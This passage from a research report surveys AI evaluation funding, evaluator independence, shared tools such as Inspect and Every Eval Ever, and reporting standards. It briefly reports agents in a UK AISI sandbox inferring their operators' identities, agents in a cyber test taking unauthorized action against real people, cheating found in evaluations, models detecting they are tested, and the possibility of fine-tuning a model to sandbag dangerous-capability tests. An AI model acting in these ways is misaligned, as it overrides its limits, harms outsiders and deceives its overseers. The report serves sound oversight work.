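The AI Safety Fund is harder to classify. Its first round went to researchers it had approached about new evaluation methods, red-teaming and benchmarks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. For the second round, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, but doesn't say how much each received. Judging by the titles:

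- Seven develop or run tests, including a benchmark for AI-driven experimental design from FutureHouse and two studies of how much AI helps people with cybersecurity work.
- Four deal with other safety problems, such as monitoring agents for scheming or detecting dangerous proteins.
- None is mainly about whether tests are valid or reliable.

A project's title is weak evidence of what the research covers. A team that builds a benchmark may spend months checking its validity, and FAR.AI's project on the "safety-adversary gap" could easily include research on methods. But a funder who wanted to pay for the science Apollo described would probably have funded at least a few projects devoted to it.

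Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals came closest to funding a science of evaluations. It listed the subject as one of its three areas and cited Apollo's post, Miller's paper on error bars, Sclar and colleagues' work on prompt layouts and *AI Agents That Matter*. These citations are direct evidence that the calls for such a science reached a major funder. But those calls can't explain the programs of 2023, because Open Philanthropy launched its first request for proposals two months before Apollo's post appeared.

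The call's questions about method included how much each extra hour spent on prompts, tools or fine-tuning improves a score, whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and whether a developer could fine-tune a model to fail a dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing. The call also suggested bounties for beating the scores that companies report, which would put METR's idea of a second elicitation team into practice. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a list of the awards, so it is unclear how much of the money went to these questions.

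Anthropic's initiative also included some research on methods. The company offered to fund datasets for checking how reliably models grade other models' answers, and software that would let experts write tests without programming. It also wanted regular uplift trials with thousands of participants, and offered to help build the necessary volunteer networks. There is no obvious public list of what it funded.

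Salaried staff, rather than grant recipients, did much of the statistical work. Miller worked at Anthropic, the UK institute produced HiBayES, and NIST published the report on generalized accuracy. Grants for an organization's general costs can also pay for research on methods without being labeled as funding for it. Epoch AI, for example, received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, the year it published its method for combining benchmarks.

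The academic critics, who wanted tests built around particular uses and longer studies of users, got less of what they asked for. The 2023 call excluded randomized trials of AI's effects, tests of fairness, and projects that apply AI in medicine or other beneficial fields. Some of this work could have qualified for the much smaller companion call. Anthropic invited tests of discrimination, emotional attachment and over-reliance, and the UK's systemic safety grants were open to research on AI's wider effects, but the largest sums with a known purpose went to tests of what agents can do at their best.

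### When a developer pays

A developer can influence evaluation research by choosing which risks and researchers to fund, even if it never interferes with the results. The AI Safety Fund at first had some protection against this, because the Meridian Institute administered it independently and philanthropic donors contributed alongside the four companies. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, then took over the management, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum was in charge when the second round of grants was announced. There is no sign that it avoided awkward subjects, since the grants include several tests that could produce unwelcome results for the donors, but the fund had lost independent administration, its main structural safeguard.

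The first-round research was limited to deployed models, so it also did not address whether to release a model, the decision that matters most to Apollo and METR.

Anthropic's initiative involved the developer more closely, since applicants could work with Anthropic's specialists to improve their tests. Anthropic's earlier experience with outside auditors suggested that this could make the tests better, but it also lets the developer learn about a test before anyone uses it to judge the developer's models.

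FrontierMath shows how such an arrangement can weaken trust in a score. Epoch AI developed this set of very hard mathematics problems with OpenAI, which Epoch AI's *Funders* lists as a partner. Leading models solved less than 2% of the problems when Epoch first released the benchmark. OpenAI then reported about 25% for its o3 model. Coefficient Giving cited the result as a sign of rapid progress, but added that OpenAI had run the test itself, had access to the benchmark and had used much more computing power than earlier tests. These facts don't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but they make the score weaker evidence than the same result from an independent tester would have been.

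Epoch still takes paid work from developers, and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it discloses sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. In 2026 it also audited FrontierMath's data in a project with OpenAI. Epoch invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks.

METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it now also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. Under an earlier policy described by METR's founder, Barnes, these employees could give if they weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of METR's funding. Barnes also explained that the policy has a drawback, because METR competes with AI companies for the same researchers and the companies' pay keeps rising.

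METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot. METR (2026) reported that thieves who stole one of its access keys used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, all provided free by a single developer. That figure doesn't measure METR's own use, but METR noted that the account had no spending limit.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars isn't independent. The objection is only partly convincing. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and charging a nonprofit for this would make outside tests rarer. However, METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering that it would otherwise have to pay for, and a developer could withdraw this subsidy after a critical report.

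Gyges also traced METR's donations, and wrote that the main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic and that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspected that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but conceded that this was impossible to prove. If the point about investors is right, it applies to much of the field, including the $25 million for agent benchmarks and most of Epoch's grants. An investor's interest is less direct than a developer's, since the investor doesn't run the tests or decide what an evaluator may publish, but it is still a reason to want more kinds of donor.

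There were also personal ties between Open Philanthropy and METR. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote most of the 2023 call, was married to the founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in the call, which listed METR's tasks as an example of eligible work. Cotra now works at METR.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out its expectations for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that a fee from Anthropic needn't make it dependent,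 but the fee does give it a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Listed companies also pay their own auditors, but the law regulates that relationship, and AI evaluation has no comparable rules.

### Larger gifts to fewer organizations

Some of the largest recent sums have gone to established organizations instead of open calls. The shift began in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a group of donors, raised about $38 million for METR and RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In late 2025, METR (2025) sought around $5 million for each of its three main areas of work. METR's *Updates* reports that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is nearly three times the total of the 2023 benchmark call, though the money will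 also pay for research on monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents.

Epoch received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost half of the funder's grants to it since 2022. Large grants like this let an organization hire staff and choose its own research questions, including questions about method, but they do less for a university team with a good idea for checking whether a popular benchmark is valid.

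Public money has come from several sources. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors and has a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. The UK's largest recent grant program, however, is for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute. Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, so government programs don't always keep evaluators' funders separate from the AI companies.

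The AI Safety Fund plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. If it counted the validity of dangerous-capability tests among these obstacles, even a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for a useful study, such as one comparing models' benchmark scores with their results in uplift trials.

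## Which workshops and coalitions were formed, and what did they produce?

Most grants paid separate teams to build their own tests. Researchers, companies and testing organizations also set up joint workshops and standing groups so that evaluators would run and report tests in the same way. A few have produced data, tests or rules that people now use, while others have mostly published recommendations.

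### EvalEval and the academic workshops

Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh, and EleutherAI host the EvalEval Coalition, whose name is short for "evaluating evaluations". Hugging Face is a company that distributes open models and datasets, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains open models. EleutherAI gives the coalition's aim as improving "the science and practice of language model evaluation" (*EvalEval Coallition*).

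The coalition's early work was about effects on society. EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations* (2024) announced a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on 15 December 2024. It pointed out that NeurIPS had pushed authors to consider the harm their research might do, but that there was no standard way to assess that harm. According to EvalEval, the workshop started the coalition's latest projects. EvalEval divides these projects among working groups for research, infrastructure and organization. Its framework for classifying social impacts, refined at earlier workshops, is now a chapter in an Oxford handbook.

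*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with nearly fifty authors, describes a tool that puts published test results into a standard record. The tool covers 5,816 models, with results from 30 organizations gathered through a shared collection called Every Eval Ever. Reuel and colleagues note that most earlier reporting formats remained proposals because nobody had built the software to fill them in. A single team can publish a format, but it would struggle to gather results from 30 organizations and keep them current.

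Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held a workshop on third-party evaluation in 2024. Participants wanted legal protection for evaluators, standard practices and better terminology, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Legal protection matters because testing a safeguard means trying to break it, which a company's terms of use may forbid. An outside evaluator who finds a serious flaw could then lose access to the model or face a lawsuit.

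The request for better terminology matters in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, writes about "assessments" and explicitly excludes auditing, while the institute AVERI uses "audit" for an inspection of a company's practices as well as its models. A company could pass an assessment and describe itself as independently checked without having been audited in AVERI's sense.

### MLCommons' safety grades

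MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, formed an AI safety working group in October 2023. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities took part. In December 2024, MLCommons released AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to more than 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Other models evaluate the answers, and each chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

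To earn AILuminate's top grade, a chatbot must break the benchmark's rules in fewer than 0.1% of its answers. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent prompts, even if the chatbot made no mistakes. AILuminate has enough prompts to show it overall, but if they were split evenly, each category would have only about 2,000, too few to show the same rate for violent crime alone.

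### The developers' reports

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Besides managing the AI Safety Fund, it publishes a series of reports on how companies carry out their own safety policies. Earlier reports covered danger thresholds, capability tests and safeguards. The fourth, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), describes three jobs an outsider can do:

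- *Confirmation*: check the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods, or examining the reasoning that leads from results to a safety claim.
- *Robustness*: test the model with methods the developer didn't use, including attacks on its safeguards.
- *Supplementation*: provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's advice on confirmation is close to what the academic critics wanted. The Forum says reviewers should ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology, and whether a hacking contest tests attack skills or puzzle solving. If there isn't enough money to repeat everything, it suggests repeating results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating even these requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules,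 which the Forum admits are often difficult to provide.

The report contains very little that a company could violate. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and mostly describes what member companies already do or have considered. Supplementation is barely a check because, as the Forum acknowledges, it is more about designing specialized tests or adding capacity than about judging safety claims.

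### AEF-1, from launch to use

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum (Transluce, *Governance*). The Forum launched in San Diego with speakers from Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). It released AEF-1, a standard dated 4 December 2025 that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. By November 2026 the Forum had twelve members, including the Center for Democracy and Technology (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

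SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard when it tests models before release:

| Condition in AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Enough access and resources | Asks for a version without safety filters, and states publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses whether the developer paid, and never accepts payment that depends on the result |
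| Control of the analysis | Chooses the methods and writes its own public report |
| Transparent methods and results | Reports which tests, scaffolds and model versions it used |
| Protection of sensitive information | Lets the developer point out business secrets before publication, but not remove unfavorable findings |

SecureBio also regularly compares models' scores on a held-out set with their scores on its other tasks to detect contamination. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tell which tasks to train for.

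Other evaluators have used AEF-1. METR filled in the standard's checklist for a report on frontier AI risks in May 2026. Transluce wrote a funding policy to meet AEF-1's requirement that evaluators publish rules on conflicts of interest. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations, and none came directly from AI developers.

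The Forum's contribution was to get several evaluators to accept these conditions together. When each evaluator negotiates alone, a developer can choose the one that demands the least, and a common minimum makes that harder.

So far, though, the known users of AEF-1 are mostly organizations that helped draft it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about placing evaluators inside AI companies, cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three contributed to the standard, METR through its staff. Adoption by an evaluator that wasn't involved would be better evidence that the standard is becoming a norm.

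Use of the standard has also exposed gaps. The checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objected that someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually set a period that such disclosures must cover, and one leading journal uses 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the checklist question was still "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence is the disclosure section of METR's own report, where METR told readers more than the question required.

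AEF-1 also bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor, which might benefit from a harsh report. The evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's stake. Both gaps look easy to close in a second version. It is harder to write a rule for another of Bak-Coleman's concerns, that an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back.

### AVERI and the case for audits

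AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants outside checks to cover whole AI companies. Miles Brundage co-founded it in 2025 after seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, and it launched publicly in January 2026. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage said of the companies, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts."

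AVERI defines an audit as a process in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge the developer's systems and practices against agreed standards. When AVERI launched, Brundage and more than 30 other researchers proposed four levels of assurance. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

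AVERI is a think tank and doesn't intend to become a regular auditor, though Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it planned some pilot audits to show that auditing can work. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* objected that AVERI's blueprint leaves open who would perform the audits and on what basis, and argued that the companies being audited shouldn't pay for them.

The institute is also working on tools, and its co-founder Sean McGregor released BenchRisk, which rates the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and vouch for their quality without revealing the questions. This could ease the conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny, although a good rating for a test would not show how well the company had elicited the model's abilities.

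AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and its staff helped write AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". A stricter standard would specify practical details such as when auditors may see information about a model's training and whether they should work on company-issued laptops.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by its launch. Its donors include Coefficient Giving and non-executive employees of AI companies, and no donor provides a majority of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models.

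### How membership affects the advice

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' group, and the evaluators' forum both want tests to have independent judgment, clear methods and relevant expertise. They disagree about who should decide when an outside assessment is useful. The Frontier Model Forum leaves that decision to each company, whereas the evaluators, in their letter, ask every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators.

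Each position suits the members who hold it. Developers have to pay for outside tests, protect their secrets and accept any delay to a release. Evaluators would get more access and more work if their recommendations became standard. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to discount developers' claims that outside testing is rarely needed and evaluators' claims that it is always needed.

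Groups with mixed membership can work on shared measurements without first agreeing on who may inspect a company. Developers and academics in MLCommons, for example, could build a test together. NIST's consortium, originally attached to the US AI Safety Institute, now has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and NIST has invited more organizations to join. The International Network's Seoul meeting also included industry and civil society groups, according to the UK's AI Security Institute.

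The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta started in 2023, announced a project to classify existing evaluations and catalog software for running them. The alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* describes the project as a way to bring together work scattered across the industry.

### What is in use

| Body | Main product | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| EvalEval | Shared results and a reporting tool | Live, with results from 30 organizations |
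| MLCommons | AILuminate | Released as a working test with grades |
| AI Evaluator Forum | AEF-1 | Used by at least three evaluators that helped write it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on evaluation practice | Guidance that describes members' practices |
| AVERI | Framework for audits, BenchRisk | BenchRisk released; audits at the pilot stage when AVERI launched |
| AI Alliance | Catalog of evaluations | Announced as a plan |
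| Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop | Demands for legal protection and common practices | Recommendations |

If companies granted the legal protection that the university workshop recommended, outside testing could benefit more than it would from another database. But that protection depends on companies or lawmakers, while EvalEval could build its tool without their permission.

### Too many groups, or too few people?

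So many groups could spread the field's effort too thin. Brundage wrote in January 2026 that many nonprofits and companies were appearing, and that they were starting and ending projects. More followed, such as Guidelight AI Standards, which assesses companies' safety practices. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) introduced it as a new organization.

The clearest evidence of wasted effort is in paperwork. Reuel and colleagues compared their tool with 15 earlier formats, tools and datasets, none of which covered everything they thought a reader needed. They also found that forms and checklists make teams repeat one another's work. For testing itself, the Frontier Model Forum complained of the opposite problem in 2025, a shortage of outside organizations able to carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Unlike more reporting formats, a larger number of capable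 testers would help with that shortage.

Bak-Coleman objects that the groups are less separate than their number suggests. As Gyges did for METR, Bak-Coleman traces evaluators' money through charities back to investors in AI companies, and finds that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, an AVERI donor. Many of the organizations also have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have come under attack for those links.

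Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field where much of the expertise comes from AI companies. Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but doesn't show that they changed any result. Still, agreement among twelve members is weaker evidence when many of them share donors and former employers, and people who distrust one group may distrust the others too.

Two proposals would create a central body to oversee evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an organization to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer choose who tests them. Brundage suggests a body that could impose fines and withdraw accreditation, like the US board that oversees financial auditors. Either body could set the look-back period that AEF-1 lacks and apply it to evaluators that never joined the Forum.

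## Which software and shared data came out of the calls?

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B had two published scores on the MMLU exam, 63.7% and 48.8%. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, attribute the gap to different *harnesses*, the programs that give a model a test's questions and grade its answers. More than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, so two laboratories can easily run the same test in different ways. Shared software lets them run it the same way, or at least see how their methods differ.

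### How Inspect works

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released its evaluation framework, Inspect, as open-source software in spring 2024. UK AISI's *Inspect* introduces the framework with a version of the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a person can recognize someone else's false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it.

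| Part of Inspect | In this example | What it makes explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A table of questions and correct answers ("pantry") | Which questions the model gets |
| Solver | The model reasons step by step, answers, then criticizes its own answer | Prompts, tools and number of steps |
| Scorer | A language model compares the answer with the correct one | What counts as right |
| Log | A record of the settings, software versions and every answer | Details that a published score leaves out |

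For an agent test, the solver can be a whole scaffold. To test another company's model, the evaluator changes only one setting. Two teams can still write different solvers for the same dataset, but each can read the other's code instead of guessing why the scores differ.

Many outside evaluators now use Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research tried it for three months, dropped its own framework and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, which other governments also use. More than 240 people have contributed to the software. UK AISI also says companies use Inspect, but its announcement doesn't name any of the large AI developers.

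Inspect was probably under way before the calls could have had much effect. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that by 5 February 2024, two weeks after Apollo's post, the institute was already testing models before their release, so it needed software of this kind anyway. Anthropic had asked for easy-to-install testing software the previous October. But JJ Allaire says he created Inspect for a different reason, to give governments, researchers and AI companies a common foundation for testing models.

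In June 2026, UK AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which explains the equipment and working methods around Inspect. Its five layers are Evaluate (Inspect itself), Isolate (containing agents during a test), Connect (managing calls to model providers), Run (the researcher's workspace) and Scale (hosting the largest open models). The Playbook draws on two years of the institute's own work, which is a better explanation for it than any outside call.

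Isolating agents has proved difficult even for UK AISI. In April 2026, the institute reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Later that year, it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In October, it described the security changes it had made since then and said more work remained, so a team that copies the Playbook should check for later changes.

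### The library's quality rules

Inspect Evals is a companion library of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it, according to the group's *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. Outsiders can list their own evaluations in a register, but only approved contributors can propose changes to the library's code.

The minimum output recommended in Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* is accuracy and its standard error for tests with right and wrong answers, and the mean and its standard error for tests with numerical scores. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers report uncertainty, so a default like this could add standard errors to many results without requiring each evaluator to learn statistics. Inspect also averages repeated attempts at each question before it combines scores across questions, as Miller recommended.

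The default is still only a minimum, because a plain standard error can be too small for grouped questions or short tests.

Other rules deal with faults that a standard error can't detect:

- Link to an exact version of the dataset, so that a later edit can't change the test unnoticed.
- Have a capable model attempt the task, to check that limits on time and messages are generous enough.
- Include a "gold" solver that gives known correct answers, to check that the scorer accepts them.
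- Let a broken run crash instead of hiding the error.
- When a model acts as judge in a comparison of systems, start with 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger judge, and use them to correct its scores.

The last rule matters because a judge can be consistently too generous. Suppose it accepts 80% of answers but experts would accept 65%. More questions would only narrow the error bar around 80%.

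These rules overlap with advice from Miller and from Zhu and colleagues. The page cites neither, so it is unclear whether the calls influenced the rules or the library's developers learned them from their own mistakes.

### Errors that only a transcript reveals

An agent's pass rate doesn't show why it failed. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on nine models, with ten attempts per agent at each task. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation filter in 30%. If the second agent could otherwise have solved half the tasks, and the filter stopped attempts at random, its pass rate would have been 35% instead of 50%.

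Errors can also raise a score or make good behavior look more meaningful than it is:

| Result | What the transcript may contain | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task failed | A refusal, a missing tool or a crash | The score understates ability |
| Task passed | An answer found online or left in the wrong place | The score overstates ability |
| Agent behaved well | A remark that this looks like a test | The behavior may not carry over to real use |

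*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. The test's error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Cheating is also common now. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

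Some transcripts are as long as a novel, so evaluators need software to search them. UK AISI and Meridian Labs, where Allaire is a founder, built Inspect Scout to do this. It runs *scanners*, which look for a pattern in each transcript and return a label or a number. Some scanners match fixed phrases such as "command not found", and others ask a language model to judge the text. Scout can also read records from other software, including Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

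Dubois and colleagues show how to build a scanner with an example from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Scores were unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read some transcripts by hand, they found refusals. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of them but missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then had a language model label each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. In a check of 400 samples, its labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time.

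That figure should be treated with caution. A single researcher supplied the correct labels, and after reviewing the results, the team widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task and claim it is unsolvable, then compared the new version with the same labeled set. The wider category is also debatable, because an agent that gives up may be unable to do the task. METR counts refusals as successes in capability tests, so an evaluator who combined METR's rule with this scanner could overestimate a weak model's capabilities.

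Some scanners based on language models start solving the task instead of grading it, and some report text that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to make the scanner cite the relevant passage and to check a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag, though they don't know how large that sample should be.

The calls had a traceable influence here. The guide cites METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines and uses their term "spurious failures". Its authors include some of the people who had asked for better agent tests: Sayash Kapoor, who led the Princeton work on such tests, and two UK AISI researchers who had helped write Zhu and colleagues' checklist. CAISI, the US government's center, also contributed, after it had found cheating in its own tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that the center helped shape Scout's features around its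 own needs.

### A common format for results

Most published scores are produced without Inspect. Every Eval Ever, the EvalEval Coalition's shared collection, puts results from any source into the same format. By May 2026 it held about 230,000 results, converted from 31 formats.

Each record is a file listing who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the score means. A second, optional file holds the individual questions and answers. Contributors can leave most fields blank, because a strict format would exclude most existing results.

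The meaning of a score needs its own field because one name can cover several measures. *Perplexity*, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. If $L$ is the model's total prediction error on the text, then

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L/N},$$

but some programs use the number of tokens for $N$ and others use the number of words. For Llama-2-7B, the same $L$ gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A reader who compared the two could conclude that compressing the model had badly damaged it, when only the unit had changed.

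Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three common harnesses: Inspect, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. Each harness stores its results differently, so converting them takes more than renaming fields.

| Harness | What the converter reads | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | One structured log | The same model can have different names on different platforms |
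| HELM | Four files, plus an optional file of averages | Without the optional file, the overall score may be missing |
| LM Evaluation Harness | A results file for several tasks, plus optional files of answers | Model settings are often a single line of text that the converter has to interpret |

Conversion can introduce errors. If an answer in the LM Evaluation Harness files has no numerical score, the converter records a zero and marks the answer wrong. Anyone reanalyzing individual answers should check for these cases.

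Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results answer by answer, to test whether the format helps explain disagreements. The comparison revealed causes of disagreement that an average score would have hidden. On one benchmark, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the same HELM instructions selected different questions because the order of the rows in the data had changed.

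Most of the collection lacks the detail needed for this kind of investigation. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers rarely include the model's individual answers. Over 98% of the results are missing the name of the platform that ran the model. When two results conflict, the maintainers keep both without deciding which is right, so the collection can list both of LLaMA's MMLU scores and name the different harness used for each.

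OpenEval, a separate project, has collected more than 8 million individual answers from 64 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues are working with similar projects to combine the data. There are early signs of others using the Every Eval Ever format. For example, developers of the website software Drupal have proposed storing their AI test results in it.

Of these tools, Every Eval Ever most clearly came out of a call. IBM Research traces it to the coalition's December 2024 workshop on evaluating evaluations, and the project launched 14 months later.

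### NIST's undisclosed tests

A public record makes a test easier to check but also easier to train on. NIST chose to keep the test data secret in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July 2026. There are two ways to take part (NIST, 2026). A *data provider* submits a task and an original dataset that nobody else can get, and learns how leading models perform on it. A *model provider* submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

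AITE began with three tests and results from one model. In each test, the model receives text and images and responds in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variations in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognizing public safety events.

A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, so a high score can't come from memorized answers. The questions have to stay inside NIST's closed environment, because a developer could keep any that NIST sent to its servers. NIST also posts every submitted system's results under the submitting organization's name, which makes it harder to enter ten versions of a model and mention only the best.

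Because NIST keeps its test questions private, outsiders can't check the answer key. Researchers found the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks. NIST publishes a plan for each test and will report measures of uncertainty with the scores, so outsiders can judge the design but can't find wrong answers. NIST could reduce this problem by releasing old questions after replacing them, or by letting a few independent experts inspect the data in confidence.

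AITE looks more like an extension of the open technology evaluations that NIST has run for decades, in fields such as biometrics and information retrieval, than a response to Anthropic's 2023 request for a leaderboard. It does resemble the leaderboard Anthropic requested, which was to be modeled on NIST's face recognition tests. But Anthropic wanted a leaderboard for safety, and none of AITE's first three tests covers dangerous capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data or tasks.

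### What software cannot settle

Software can record an evaluator's choices, such as how much computing power an agent may use, but the evaluator still has to make them. In 2026, UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both agents' measured ability and how fast the best ones seemed to improve. Two laboratories could therefore run the same Inspect code with different limits and disagree about whether a model is dangerous, even if both kept perfect logs.

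The main limit of software is that it can't determine whether a test measures the right thing. In the Sally-Anne example, Hannah moved the sweater, so she has no false belief about where it is. A model can answer "pantry" just by tracking the sweater. If the question were where Noah would look, the answer would be the bucket, and the model would have to separate Noah's belief from the sweater's actual location.

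Questions about Hannah are a useful control because they show whether the model followed the story. But if they made up three quarters of the test, a model that failed every question about false beliefs could still score 75%. Inspect would report that score with a standard error, Every Eval Ever would store it correctly, and a scanner for refusals would find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, someone has to define "understanding false beliefs" and check the questions against that definition, as Wallach and colleagues recommend.

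## What should an evaluation report contain, and how often does it?

Most readers see an evaluation's score in a system card, paper or leaderboard, along with whatever explanation the evaluator chose to publish, but never open the logs. Since 2024, several groups have proposed standards for that explanation, and two large audits in 2026 examined how much explanation readers get.

### Describing the test, the method and the audit

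*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard description of a benchmark, separate from any model's score on it. A card gives the benchmark's goal, the source of its data, the formula for the score, advice on interpreting it, known limitations, and "out-of-scope uses", meaning uses that would misrepresent the benchmark. To check the template, Sokol and colleagues generated cards automatically from papers about existing benchmarks and asked the benchmarks' creators to correct them.

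Their sample card for BBQ, the stereotype test, shows how much a card depends on what people know when they write it. It lists just two limitations, that BBQ covers only certain kinds of social bias and only US English. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Anyone choosing a bias test needs to know that, so somebody has to keep the cards up to date.

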